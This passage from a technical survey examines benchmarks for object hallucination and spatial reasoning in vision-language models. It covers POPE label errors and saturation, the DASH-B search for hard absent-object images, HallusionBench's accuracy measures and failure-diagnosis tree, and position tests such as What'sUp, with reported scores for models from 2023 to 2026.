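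On the corrected labels, the false-positive rate is 31.0% for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and 4.7% for PaliGemma-3B, so label errors don't explain the gap. PaliGemma-3B's F1 rises to 89.8%, while InternVL2.5-26B-MPO's stays at 83.5%. But InternVL2.5-26B-MPO misses 3 of the 1,187 objects that are present, compared with 161 for PaliGemma-3B. Someone who needs to find every instance of an object and can check the results afterwards might prefer it.

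Yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, doesn't explain all those false positives. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO mostly gives them for objects that would fit the scene. A model that ignored the image would have about the same false-positive rate on all three sets, but this model's rate was only 7.1% on the random set, where it answered "yes" to 51.5% of the questions.

Experiments on other open models support the same conclusion. *Seeing without Looking* compared the probabilities that models gave to "yes" and "no". Without an image, the models had little preference for either answer. They leaned more toward "yes" when shown the original scene with the object they were asked about replaced by another. A test without images would therefore underestimate how often these models invent objects in realistic scenes.

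A model can also have a high false-positive rate when its share of "yes" answers is close to the ideal 50%. Ovis2-1B answered "yes" to 51.3% of the adversarial questions but had 224 false positives, a rate of 14.9%. Its share of "yes" answers stayed near 50% because it also wrongly answered "no" 186 times.

### How close current scores are to the limit

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are a poor measure of their ability. POPE was close to this point by 2025. PaliGemma-3B answered "yes" to 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked these 137 and found that the object was present in 35 of the images and ambiguous in 31, so only 71 of the answers were clear hallucinations.

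That check makes the model look better than it is, because it covers only the answers POPE had marked wrong. When Neuhaus and Hein relabeled everything, PaliGemma-3B's false positives over the three sets rose from 138 to 159. The model had also said "yes" to some objects that COCO wrongly listed as present, and each of those errors counts three times because the three sets share the same questions labeled "yes".

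The relabeling makes it possible to estimate the highest meaningful score on the original labels. A model that answered every clear question correctly would still disagree with POPE's labels on 144 of the 3,000 random questions, 178 of the popular ones and 172 of the adversarial ones, because those labels are wrong. Its accuracy would be about 94% to 95% if it agreed with COCO on every ambiguous question, and about 89% to 91% if it agreed on only half of them.

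Recent models are already in this range. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports accuracy on each set for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, and for DeepEyes-7B, which can zoom in on parts of an image before answering. In their method, also called SpecLook, the small model answers, checks its answer on a close-up and passes doubtful cases to the larger one. The last two rows give the estimates for the imaginary model.

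| Accuracy on original labels | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 92.1% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| DeepEyes-7B without zooming | 89.5% | 88.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepEyes-7B with zooming | 92.1% | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| SpecLook with DeepEyes-7B | 93.1% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| All clear questions right, half of ambiguous ones match COCO | 91.4% | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| All clear questions right, all ambiguous ones match COCO | 95.2% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

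SpecLook could be nearly perfect, or it could have reached 89% while making real mistakes and agreeing with more of COCO's doubtful labels. These results show that the original labels aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

POPE can still detect large differences in how models handle plausible but absent objects. Half the questions in each set are about absent objects, and the "yes" questions are the same in both sets, so for each point of accuracy a model loses between the random and adversarial sets, its error rate on absent objects rises by two points. For DeepEyes-7B, that rise was about 21 points with zooming and about 4 points without it. Some of the extra errors may be missing answers rather than false "yes" answers, because Ding and Zhang scored unanswered questions as wrong. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it fits their observation that zooming in tends to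 make models report absent objects.

Gains of about a point may be real, but they need confirming on corrected labels. SpecLook's lead over Qwen3-VL-2B is 30 to 45 questions per set. In *CausalLens*, a new method for reducing hallucinations raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the popular set to 88.9%, compared with 88.1% for an older method, a difference of 24 questions in a set with 178 wrong labels.

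Training on COCO makes high scores harder to interpret. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 160,000 POPE-style questions built from COCO's labels. They also tested an extra training objective that ties each part of the image to the words for what it shows. With both, accuracy on the popular set rose from 86.77% to 93.87%, which left 184 wrong answers. A model that got every clear question right would still have 178 answers marked wrong, so to reach this score it could disagree with COCO on only 6 of the 273 ambiguous questions. It seems more likely that the trained model had learned some of COCO's labeling patterns, including its mistakes. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained it on a different task that also used COCO images, accuracy reached only 87.90%.

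Some researchers have started to use the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) tests a method that hides the most prominent parts of an image and then penalizes words to which the model still gives a high probability. On the COCO images with RePOPE's labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B with this method had F1 scores of 90.5% (random), 88.6% (popular) and 86.2% (adversarial). The paper used these images to compare the method's settings, whose scores differed by about a point at most. Its comparison with the unmodified model seems to pool COCO with two other image collections whose labels RePOPE didn't correct, so it's unclear how much the method helps on corrected labels.

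### Harder absent objects in DASH-B

Correcting the labels does little to reduce saturation, because most of POPE's absent objects are still easy for models to rule out. Augustin and colleagues instead searched the web for photographs that lead models to report objects that aren't there.

Their search, called DASH, covered 380 object types. For each one, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. One version of DASH used these descriptions as search queries. The other turned them into generated images and adjusted each image to minimize

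−log P(model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The sum is small when the vision-language model answers that the object is present and a separate object detector does not detect it. DASH then searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for real photographs similar to each query. It kept those where the model wrongly answered that the object was present and the detector did not detect it, then searched for similar photographs to see whether the error was systematic.

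Across PaliGemma-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models, this turned up more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. Some of the errors are easy to explain, such as when one LLaVA-NeXT model hallucinated Baumkuchen, a German layered cake, in pictures of German festivals and traditional buildings. Others are stranger, such as when PaliGemma-3B hallucinated a leopard in pictures of beads. POPE could not have caught either error, because Baumkuchen isn't one of COCO's object types and COCO's photographs don't include enough unusual scenes.

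The benchmark, DASH-B, uses a small part of this collection. Augustin and colleagues kept the images for which two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B, also gave the wrong answer. Two people then confirmed that the object was absent, which left 1,341 images for 70 objects. The final benchmark adds an equal number of images that contain the objects.

The table compares false-positive rates on DASH-B with those on RePOPE, averaged over its three sets.

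| Model | False-positive rate, RePOPE | False-positive rate, DASH-B | Present objects confirmed, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-2-3B | 2.9% | 59.1% | 96.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.3% | 39.8% | 90.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.0% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 5.4% | 69.0% | 98.6% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 13.9% | 42.7% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 20.6% | 45.2% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 23.0% | 95.7% |

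Ovis2-4B, which had the best F1 on RePOPE, reported far more absent objects on DASH-B than either InternVL model. A low false-positive rate on COCO's everyday objects evidently doesn't guarantee a low one on rarer objects or in more unusual scenes.

Every absent-object image in DASH-B was chosen because it caused false positives in several models, so the benchmark's rates don't estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. This selection also makes some comparisons unfair. PaliGemma-3B had a false-positive rate of 73.6%, but it was one of the three models DASH targeted. These results date from 2025, so they don't show how well current models would do.

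DASH-B can still show improvements that POPE misses. When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma-3B on other images from their search, its false-positive rate on DASH-B fell from 73.6% to 54.1%, while its POPE accuracy fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%.

### Figures to ask for beside a POPE score

*SAKED* (2026) summarizes its POPE results as an average F1 over the three sets, with a best score of 84.95%. Models with similar average F1 scores can have very different false-positive rates. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-78B and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had average F1 scores of 88.7% and 88.8%, but their false-positive rates were 4.3% and 20.7%. *TGIF* (2026) lists accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the share of "yes" answers, which is much more useful.

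An evaluator should ask for:

- True positives, false positives, true negatives and misses for each set separately, since the adversarial set is where models differ most in how often they invent objects.
- The labels used, and the same counts on RePOPE's labels if the score is on COCO's. The number of questions left after dropping ambiguous ones should be there too.
- The number of answers that were neither "yes" nor "no", and how they were scored. GPT-4o-mini gave valid answers for only 77.5% of the images in Augustin and colleagues' POPE run, so its accuracy of 84.2% says little about its eyesight.
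- The exact question and the method for reading the answer. On one set of DASH images, PaliGemma-3B wrongly said "yes" 35% of the time to "Is OBJ in the image?", with the object's name in place of "OBJ", but 89% of the time to "Does this image have a OBJ?" It had been trained on the former wording.
- Whether the model's training included questions built from COCO's labels.
- The false-positive rate on a harder set such as DASH-B, along with the share of present objects the model confirmed. A model could get a perfect false-positive rate by always answering "no".

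If a paper leaves out the counts but gives accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, a reader can still work out the main error rates on the original, balanced sets:

False-positive rate = share of "yes" answers − accuracy + 0.5

Recall = share of "yes" answers + accuracy − 0.5

For InternVL2.5-26B-MPO on the adversarial set, the first formula gives 0.648 − 0.811 + 0.5 = 0.337, which matches the 506 false positives out of 1,500. The formulas don't work on RePOPE's labels, where present and absent objects are no longer equally common.

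## Testing with matched image pairs in HallusionBench

POPE and DASH-B measure how often a model reports absent objects, but not whether its correct answers came from the image. Guan and colleagues designed HallusionBench to test this by asking the same question about an original image and a hand-edited copy. A model that answers from memory or habit should get one version right and the other wrong. They also proposed a way to infer whether memory or poor vision caused each error, though the cause is much harder to establish.

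### Original images and edited copies

HallusionBench has 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions. Guan and colleagues took 165 of the images from the internet and made the other 181 by editing. Their edits included flipping images, covering parts of them, changing printed characters, replacing or recoloring objects, and reversing the order of frames.

The questions fall into two groups:

- **Visual dependent** questions (591) have no answer without the image, such as whether two orange circles are the same size. They cover optical illusions, geometry, posters and frame sequences, among other things.
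- **Visual supplement** questions (538) have an answer the model may already know, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. They concern charts, tables, maps and pictures of text. To find out what a model answers from memory, 178 of them come without an image.

An edit can make the image contradict facts the model learned in training. For example, on a map with New Mexico and Texas swapped, the correct answer to "Is New Mexico state larger than Texas on the map?" is "yes".

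Some edits leave the correct answer unchanged, so those items are not strictly matched pairs. In one example, two gray boxes are the same size in the original image, and the right one is smaller in the edited copy. The question is whether the right box is larger, so the correct answer is "no" both times. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from 2023, correctly answered "no" to both but missed the edit, describing the boxes in the edited copy as the same size.

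### Accuracy per question, per figure and per question pair

Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer with the correct one and mark it correct, incorrect or unclear. GPT-4 received only text. Its marks varied between runs, so they averaged three. An answer marked unclear counts as correct if the question had no image and as wrong if it had one. For every question with an image, the correct answer is "yes" or "no", so HallusionBench gives no credit for declining to answer.

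They then calculated three accuracies. Let b(I, q) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly for image I, and 0 otherwise.

- **All accuracy (aAcc)**, the share of single answers that are correct: sum of b(I, q) / number of image-question combinations.
- **Figure accuracy (fAcc)**, the share of images with no wrong answers: images where b(I, q) = 1 for every question / number of images.
- **Question pair accuracy (qAcc)**, the share of questions that the model gets right on every version of the image: questions where b(I, q) = 1 for every version / number of questions.

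Suppose a tester takes a photograph of a kettle to the left of a mug, makes a mirrored copy, and asks about each image, "Is the kettle to the left of the mug?" A model that always answers "yes" is right about the original and wrong about the copy, so its aAcc is 50% and its qAcc is zero.

A second question, "Is the kettle to the right of the mug?", shows what figure accuracy adds. The table gives the scores of four imaginary models on the two images and two questions.

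| Model's behavior | aAcc | fAcc | qAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always assumes the kettle is on the left | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sees the image correctly but reads "right" as "left" | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin (average result) | 50% | 25% | 25% |

All four have the same aAcc. A low fAcc means that a model contradicts itself about one image, and a low qAcc means that its answers don't follow changes in the image. In one real case of contradiction, Gemini Pro Vision, a Google model from 2023, said that one circle was both the same size as another and smaller than it.

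Random guessing gives a higher qAcc than always answering "yes", so a qAcc below chance may come from a consistent bias rather than unusually bad vision.

A "question pair" in HallusionBench can contain more than two questions. The benchmark has 455 of these groups, with an average of about 2.5 questions each. The 96 map questions, for example, are split evenly between no image, an original map and an edited map, so they probably form groups of three. Random yes-or-no guessing gets all three right only 12.5% of the time. This helps explain why random guessing scored 15.60% in Guan and colleagues' test, rather than the 25% expected if every group had two questions.

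### How the decision tree assigns a cause

Guan and colleagues use "language hallucination" for a conclusion the model reaches without relevant visual input, and "visual illusion" for a misreading of the image. They sort failures into these categories with a decision tree that compares a model's answers to two versions of a question.

One of their examples asks whether Delaware is the farthest north of Arizona, Oklahoma, North Carolina and Delaware.

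1. Without an image, GPT-4V answered "yes", which is correct.
2. Guan and colleagues then supplied a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped, which made "no" the correct answer.
3. GPT-4V still answered "yes".
4. The image was edited, and the wrong answer matched the earlier one, so the tree classifies the failure as language hallucination.

Without an image, LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" and wrongly named North Carolina as the farthest north. With the edited map, it answered "yes". Both answers were wrong, and they differed, so the decision tree classifies the failure as mixed.

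The table lists the paths through the tree that Guan and colleagues illustrate.

| Question type | First answer | Second answer | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual dependent | Wrong or unclear on the original | Any | Visual illusion |
| Visual dependent | Right on the original | Unclear on the edited image | Visual illusion |
| Visual dependent | Right on the original | Wrong on the edited image, same answer | Language hallucination |
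| Visual dependent | Right on the original | Wrong on the edited image, different answer | Visual illusion |
| Visual supplement | Unclear without an image | Wrong or unclear with an image | Visual illusion |
| Visual supplement | Right without an image | Unclear with an image, or wrong with an unedited one | Visual illusion |
| Visual supplement | Right without an image | Wrong on the edited image, same answer | Language hallucination |
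| Visual supplement | Right without an image | Wrong on the edited image, different answer | Visual illusion |
| Visual supplement | Wrong without an image | Right with an image | Language hallucination |
| Visual supplement | Wrong without an image | Wrong with an image, same answer | Language hallucination |
| Visual supplement | Wrong without an image | Wrong with an image, different answer | Mixed |

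### What an unchanged answer can mean

The decision tree's weakest step is diagnosing language hallucination whenever the answer doesn't change, because a vision failure can also leave the answer unchanged. GPT-4V may have seen that Delaware and Arizona had swapped places and still answered from memory. But it may also have failed to see the swap, perhaps because the encoder's features for the two maps were too similar. In that case the failure began with vision, and the model had no conflict between memory and image to resolve.

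Guan and colleagues did not separately test whether a model had seen an edit. One of them, Fuxiao Liu, later wrote in *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) that a difficulty in detecting hallucinations is that it's unclear whether a model perceived or reasoned incorrectly.

The models' written explanations help in some cases. When Guan and colleagues changed China's gold medals to 23 in a table of the 2008 Olympics, GPT-4V reported that China had 36, the figure in the row for the United States. This looks like a misreading. They also changed the place name on a poster for Beijing roast duck (to Guangxi, according to Liu), but GPT-4V reported that the Chinese characters still read "Beijing Roast Duck". It may not have read the characters at all, or its expectations may have affected how it read them, in which case the error belongs to both categories.

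The clearest sign that a model detected an edit comes from a picture of Xuanzang, the monk in the novel *Journey to the West*, with his three disciples. After Guan and colleagues replaced one disciple, LLaVA-1.5 evidently detected the girl, since it described the group as "a girl and two men", but it still answered that they were his three disciples. It may have lacked information about who the disciples were and simply counted three companions.

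Comparing the two answers also adds little when an edit changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". A model that was right before the edit and wrong after it must have said "yes" both times, so its answers can differ only if the judge also considers the explanations. In the medal table example, GPT-4V ranked the countries differently than it had without an image, so Guan and colleagues called the failure a visual illusion. With only yes/no answers, the tree would assign every failure of this kind to language hallucination.

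A bias toward answering "yes" can produce the same pattern. In most of the published examples, the edit changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", so a model that always answers "yes" gets the original right and the copy wrong without using any memorized knowledge. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 27 percentage points more often than "yes" was correct. Guan and colleagues recommend checking for this bias before trusting the later tests.

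A few questions are also ambiguous about whether they refer to the image or the world. One asks whether China has the largest population "in the world", followed by India and the United States, and comes with a chart edited to put the UK first. A model could read the chart correctly, decide it was wrong and answer about the real world. GPT-4V probably didn't do this, because it said its answer was based on the chart, but a "yes" without that explanation would have left both possibilities open.

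When humans scored the answers, HallusionBench's decision tree classed 22% of GPT-4V's failures as language hallucinations, 46% as visual illusions and 32% as mixed. For Qwen-VL, a much weaker model, the figures were 0.9%, 88% and 11%. The tree counts any failure on a visual-dependent question about an original image as a visual illusion, so a model that fails many of these questions will have a high share of visual illusions however strong its language prior is. Qwen-VL's 0.9% therefore doesn't mean that it had almost no language prior.

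A better test would add two controls. The tester could ask what the edited part of the image shows, such as the number in China's gold column, and could replace the country names with invented ones in the same type size. If a model reads the invented table reliably but fails on the real one, its vision is good enough and memory is the likely cause of the failure. For open models, researchers could examine the internal states, as Li, Zhou and colleagues did with covered objects, to check whether those states encode the edit.

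The pair scores don't depend on any of this, because they count wrong answers whatever the cause.

### The original results

Guan and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows some of the results. GPT-4 judged the answers except in the row marked "human". The last column shows the percentage of questions a model answered "yes" minus the percentage whose correct answer was "yes", in percentage points.

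| Model | qAcc | fAcc | aAcc | Excess "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (human) | 31.42% | 44.22% | 67.58% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4V | 28.79% | 39.88% | 65.28% | 5.8 |
| Claude 3 | 21.76% | 28.61% | 56.86% | 6.3 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 15.16% | 20.52% | 48.09% | 8 |
| mPLUG-Owl-v2 | 13.85% | 19.94% | 47.30% | 25 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.55% | 24.86% | 46.94% | 26 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.69% | 8.67% | 36.85% | −2 |
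| Random guessing | 15.60% | 18.21% | 45.96% | 8 |

The paper's abstract says every model other than GPT-4V scored below 16% on question pairs, but its results show Claude 3 at 21.76%. The sentence may be left over from an earlier version, because Claude 3 came out several months after the benchmark. The paper also says BLIP2-T5 and mPLUG-Owl-v2 beat random guessing on question pairs, but both scored slightly below it, and only GPT-4V and Claude 3 scored above it.

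GPT-4V's 31.42% on question pairs comes from human scoring, while only GPT-4 scored Claude 3's answers. When GPT-4 scores both models, GPT-4V leads by 7 points rather than nearly 10. Human and GPT-4 scores for GPT-4V differed by 2.6 points on question pairs and 4.3 on figures. Guan and colleagues call the difference between the two scoring methods negligible, but it is large enough to reorder models with similar scores.

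The per-question scores overstate how well the models perform. If random guessing produced "yes" about half the time, its 8-point excess of "yes" answers implies that about 42% of the labels are "yes". A model that always answered "no" would then have an aAcc of about 58%, slightly higher than Claude 3's.

Guan and colleagues also report accuracy on "easy" questions and on "hard" ones, which use edited images. By human scoring, GPT-4V got 79.56% on the easy questions and 38.37% on the hard ones. These figures probably aren't shares of single answers. Random guessing scored about 39% on both sets but 46% overall, so guessing would have had to get more than 80% of the questions without an image right to make up the difference. It seems more likely that these two scores also require several correct answers at once.

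### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Developers still report HallusionBench scores, which are now much higher than in 2023. The table combines figures from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* of November 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page, which covers smaller models in the same family.

| Model | Reported score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4 | Alibaba Cloud |
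| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.0 | Hugging Face |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.8 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.6 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 67.6 | Hugging Face |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | 66.7 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 65.7 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.1 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 63.7 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
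| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 60.4 | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |

None of the three sources specifies which type of accuracy these scores represent, and the amount of progress since 2023 depends heavily on which type it is. The next table compares GPT-4V's human-scored results with Qwen3.5's 71.4 under four interpretations of the 71.4.

| If 71.4 is ... | GPT-4V in 2023 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
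| aAcc | 67.6 | 3.8 points |
| fAcc | 44.2 | 27.2 points |
| qAcc | 31.4 | 40.0 points |
| The average of all three | 47.7 | 23.7 points |

The score is least likely to be accuracy per question. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, a score of 39.3 with minimal reasoning, which as accuracy per question would be worse than guessing on yes/no questions. Figure accuracy, question pair accuracy, or an average of all three measures would fit better.

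Reasoning before answering raises scores on this test. GPT-5 nano's score rose to 58.4 with high reasoning, and GPT-5's rose from 53.7 to 65.7. Qwen3-VL-235B's rose less, from 63.2 to 66.7.

Small differences in the first table mean little. If the scores are question pair accuracies on about 455 groups, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about ±4 points. Chance could therefore explain why Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B.

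Research papers are often clearer about which accuracy they use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) reports figure, question, easy and hard accuracy separately. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), when the researchers raised one threshold in their method from 0.1 to 0.5, qAcc fell from 13.84% to 10.76%, while fAcc rose from 12.42% to 14.73%. A paper that reported only one of these could present the same change as an improvement or a decline. All four scores are below Guan and colleagues' results for random guessing.

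The set of questions also varies. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, uses only the 951 questions that come with an image, and Stanford's AIMS collection of model answers has the same number. Leaving out the other 178 questions makes it easier to score well on question pair accuracy, because a map question then needs two correct answers rather than three. It also means the decision tree can't be used for visual supplement questions, because it needs an answer given without an image for comparison.

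EvalScope instructs models to answer "YES or NO without an explanation", so they can't withhold an answer without breaking the instruction. Other setups still use a judge model. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how models distribute attention over an image, used GPT-4 as the judge. According to its *Quickstart*, VLMEvalKit uses a judge model if the tester supplies access to one and otherwise searches the answer for "Yes" or "No". Scores from these setups aren't strictly comparable with each other or with those from 2023.

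Training may also account for some of the rise. HallusionBench's images and answers have been public since 2023, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) includes it among the fixed public tests whose contents may have entered models' training data. Developers also train models directly against the weakness it measures. Qwen3-VL's training included tasks such as counting objects in counterintuitive pictures and reading difficult clocks, which were meant to correct strong but false expectations. The improvement could be real but might not carry over to kinds of images the training didn't cover.

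Some labels are also out of date. The benchmark lists "yes" as the correct answer to the population question when no image is given, but India has since overtaken China. A current model relying on memory would answer "no", which is also the correct answer for the edited chart. The item can therefore no longer detect a model that does not use the chart.

### Reversed frame sequences

The video part has 170 questions, 69 about original sequences and 101 about edited ones. Some of the edits reverse the order of the frames, which changes the meaning of an action but leaves the objects and background the same. A model that recognizes everything in the frames but ignores their order will give the same answer for both versions. Answering "yes" when asked whether the reversed sequence shows the original action is an order hallucination.

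Guan and colleagues published five examples with GPT-4V's answers:

- Homer Simpson disappears into bushes.
- A blue car parks between two yellow cars.
- Someone puts a plug into a power outlet.
- A baby tries to put on clothes.
- The temperature rises.

GPT-4V answered "yes" to both the original and the reversed version of all five. Guan and colleagues concluded that it couldn't tell forward from reversed sequences and that existing models lacked "true temporal reasoning ability".

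The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the five examples are selected failures and Guan and colleagues don't give a separate error rate for reversed sequences. Video, geometry and illusions were among the hardest categories for the six models they compared by subject, but the video category also includes edits other than reversal.

The correct answer also changes from "yes" to "no" in all five examples, so a tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same results. This explanation is weaker for GPT-4V, whose overall bias toward "yes" was small, than it would be for LLaVA-1.5. A better test would also ask whether the car is leaving. A model that answered "yes" to both parking and leaving for the same sequence would contradict itself, which would lower its figure accuracy.

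The wording of the questions may also have made the task harder. They begin "According to the positive sequence of the images", even when the frames are reversed. A model could take "positive sequence" to mean the natural forward order and describe that. In its answer about the reversed plug sequence, GPT-4V said that the plug is inserted "in the positive sequence".

Many current evaluations also present these items as still pictures. EvalScope's 951 questions include the 170 video questions, but each question has only one image, so the frames must be combined into a single picture. The model has to work out which way to read the frames before it can judge their order. It could fail because it misread the layout, and success wouldn't show that it can follow a real video.

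The three sources for the 2025 and 2026 scores don't report results for the video questions separately. Video makes up only 15% of the full benchmark and 18% of the 951-question version, so a model could score 71.4 overall and still fail most of the reversed sequences.

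## Testing whether a model reports positions correctly

POPE's questions cover only whether objects are present, so a model can answer them all correctly and still report a kettle on the wrong side of a mug. A position test has to keep models from getting answers right just by recognizing the objects or relying on where they usually appear. The simplest way is to keep the objects the same and change only the relation between them. The best models now answer nearly every question correctly on the best-known test of this kind, but they make many more mistakes on cluttered scenes and when comparing two views.

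### Four photographs of the same two objects

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduced What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs in groups of four. Each group shows the same two objects in four arrangements. In about half the groups, an object such as a mug is on, under, or to the left or right of a table or chair. In the rest, one object is in front of, behind, or to the left or right of another on a black tabletop. Kamath and colleagues used a tripod and kept the lighting nearly constant, so little else changes within a group.

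The model is given one photograph and chooses from four captions that differ only in the preposition. For a photograph of a mug under a table, the wrong captions put the mug on the table, to its left and to its right. Every arrangement appears equally often, so a model that always chooses the caption with the mug on the table scores 25%, the same as guessing.

What'sUp has three scores:

- **Individual accuracy**, the share of photographs for which the model chooses the right caption. Guessing gives 25%.
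- **Pair accuracy**, the share of opposite pairs, such as left and right, for which it gets both photographs right. Guessing gives 1/4², or about 6%.
- **Set accuracy**, the share of groups for which it gets all four right. Guessing gives 1/4⁴, or about 0.4%.

In 2023, the best of 18 models had an individual accuracy of 47.8%, while people got all 100 sampled examples right. *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on the same test. The table gives individual, pair and set accuracy, in that order.

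| Model | Table and chair photographs | Tabletop photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5 / 99.5 / 99.0% | 99.5 / 99.0 / 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.5 / 99.5 / 99.0% | 99.3 / 98.5 / 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 99.0 / 98.5 / 97.1% | 95.6 / 91.7 / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 / 76.7 / 53.4% | 83.6 / 71.1 / 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 / 70.9 / 48.5% | 62.7 / 35.3 / 5.9% |

GPT-4o's tabletop results show why the stricter scores are useful. It got 62.7% of individual photographs right. If it had been equally likely to fail on any photograph, it would have gotten about 15% of the complete sets right (0.627⁴). It got only 5.9%, which suggests that it favored some prepositions and so failed on the same arrangements across sets.

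How well a model does also depends on the format of the question. *RECAP* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turned the What'sUp captions into 3,280 yes/no questions, three quarters of them about false relations, and also used questions from VSR, an older collection about spatial relations. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right caption about 96% of the time in Deng and colleagues' test. But it wrongly answered "yes" to 21.8% of the questions about false relations on one of *RECAP*'s benchmarks and 27.4% on the other. The rates for InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B ranged from 67.2% to 86.3%.

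A model can choose the best of four captions even if it would have accepted two or three of them separately. A yes/no question removes that comparison. The two studies also obtained the answers differently, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, a 99% score on captions doesn't imply a 1% false-positive rate on yes/no questions.

### Cluttered scenes and moving cameras

What'sUp photographs contain two prominent objects and hardly any background. When Deng and colleagues asked about pairs of objects in ordinary indoor scenes, GPT-5 was 87.0% accurate and Qwen3-VL-32B was 76.0% accurate. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) used photographs with an average of 21 objects, many partly hidden. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 62.7% of the 212 four-option questions on relative position. Across all six question categories, which include navigation and depth, the best model scored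 54.9% and people scored 87.6%.

Deng and colleagues' main test uses two photographs of the same scene. Between them, the camera moves sideways and turns, keeping roughly the same object in view. The model must choose between "Move left while yawing right" and "Move right while yawing left", where yawing means turning to the side. The table gives F1 scores for scenes from two collections, averaged over the two possible answers.

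| | 7 Scenes | ScanNet |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| LoFTR, a program that matches points between images | 0.99 | 0.92 |

People scored 0.91 on a sample of 40 pairs from both collections. GPT-5's answers were also often inconsistent. Showing the two photographs in the opposite order reverses the correct answer, but GPT-5 reversed its answer for only 59.7% of 300 pairs. Random guessing would reverse it for about half.

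These results are compatible with near-perfect scores on What'sUp because the tasks need different abilities. In What'sUp, the relation is visible in a single picture, whereas the camera test requires the model to find the same objects in both pictures, work out how they shifted and infer how the camera moved. The model also has to take depth into account. Moving the camera left shifts everything in the picture right, and turning it to the right shifts everything back to the left. Together, these movements leave the central object roughly where it was, while nearer objects shift right and more distant ones shift left.

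Simpler versions of the task help locate the difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.90 when the camera made only one kind of movement, although it did no better than guessing on roll, where the camera tilts sideways. It was almost perfect when the prompt described how an object had shifted and explained that the camera moves the opposite way. It did much worse when it had to work out the shift from the pictures, scoring 0.58 compared with about 0.28 for guessing. GPT-5 therefore seems to struggle mainly with comparing the two views rather than with applying the rule about camera movement.

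### Longer questions about left and right

In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models on 899 questions about photographs from GQA, a collection with labels for objects and their relations. They chose long questions, such as whether there are kittens to the right of some bread that is itself to the right of a knife. The correct answer is "no" because the animal beside the bread is a bird.

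The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures with the Wilson method.

| First relation in the question | Questions | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of | 314 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Right of | 327 | 0.83 | 0.78–0.87 |
| In front of | 15 | 0.93 | 0.70–0.99 |
| Above | 12 | 0.83 | 0.55–0.95 |
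| Next to | 8 | 1.00 | 0.68–1.00 |
| Below | 4 | 1.00 | 0.51–1.00 |
| Behind | 3 | 1.00 | 0.44–1.00 |

Only the first two rows have enough questions to be useful. Sousa and colleagues warn about the small samples but also suggest that Claude does better on relations such as "in front of" because it can guess them from which objects usually appear together. Each of these relations has 15 questions or fewer, and Claude's perfect score on "behind" comes from three, so the data can't support that explanation.

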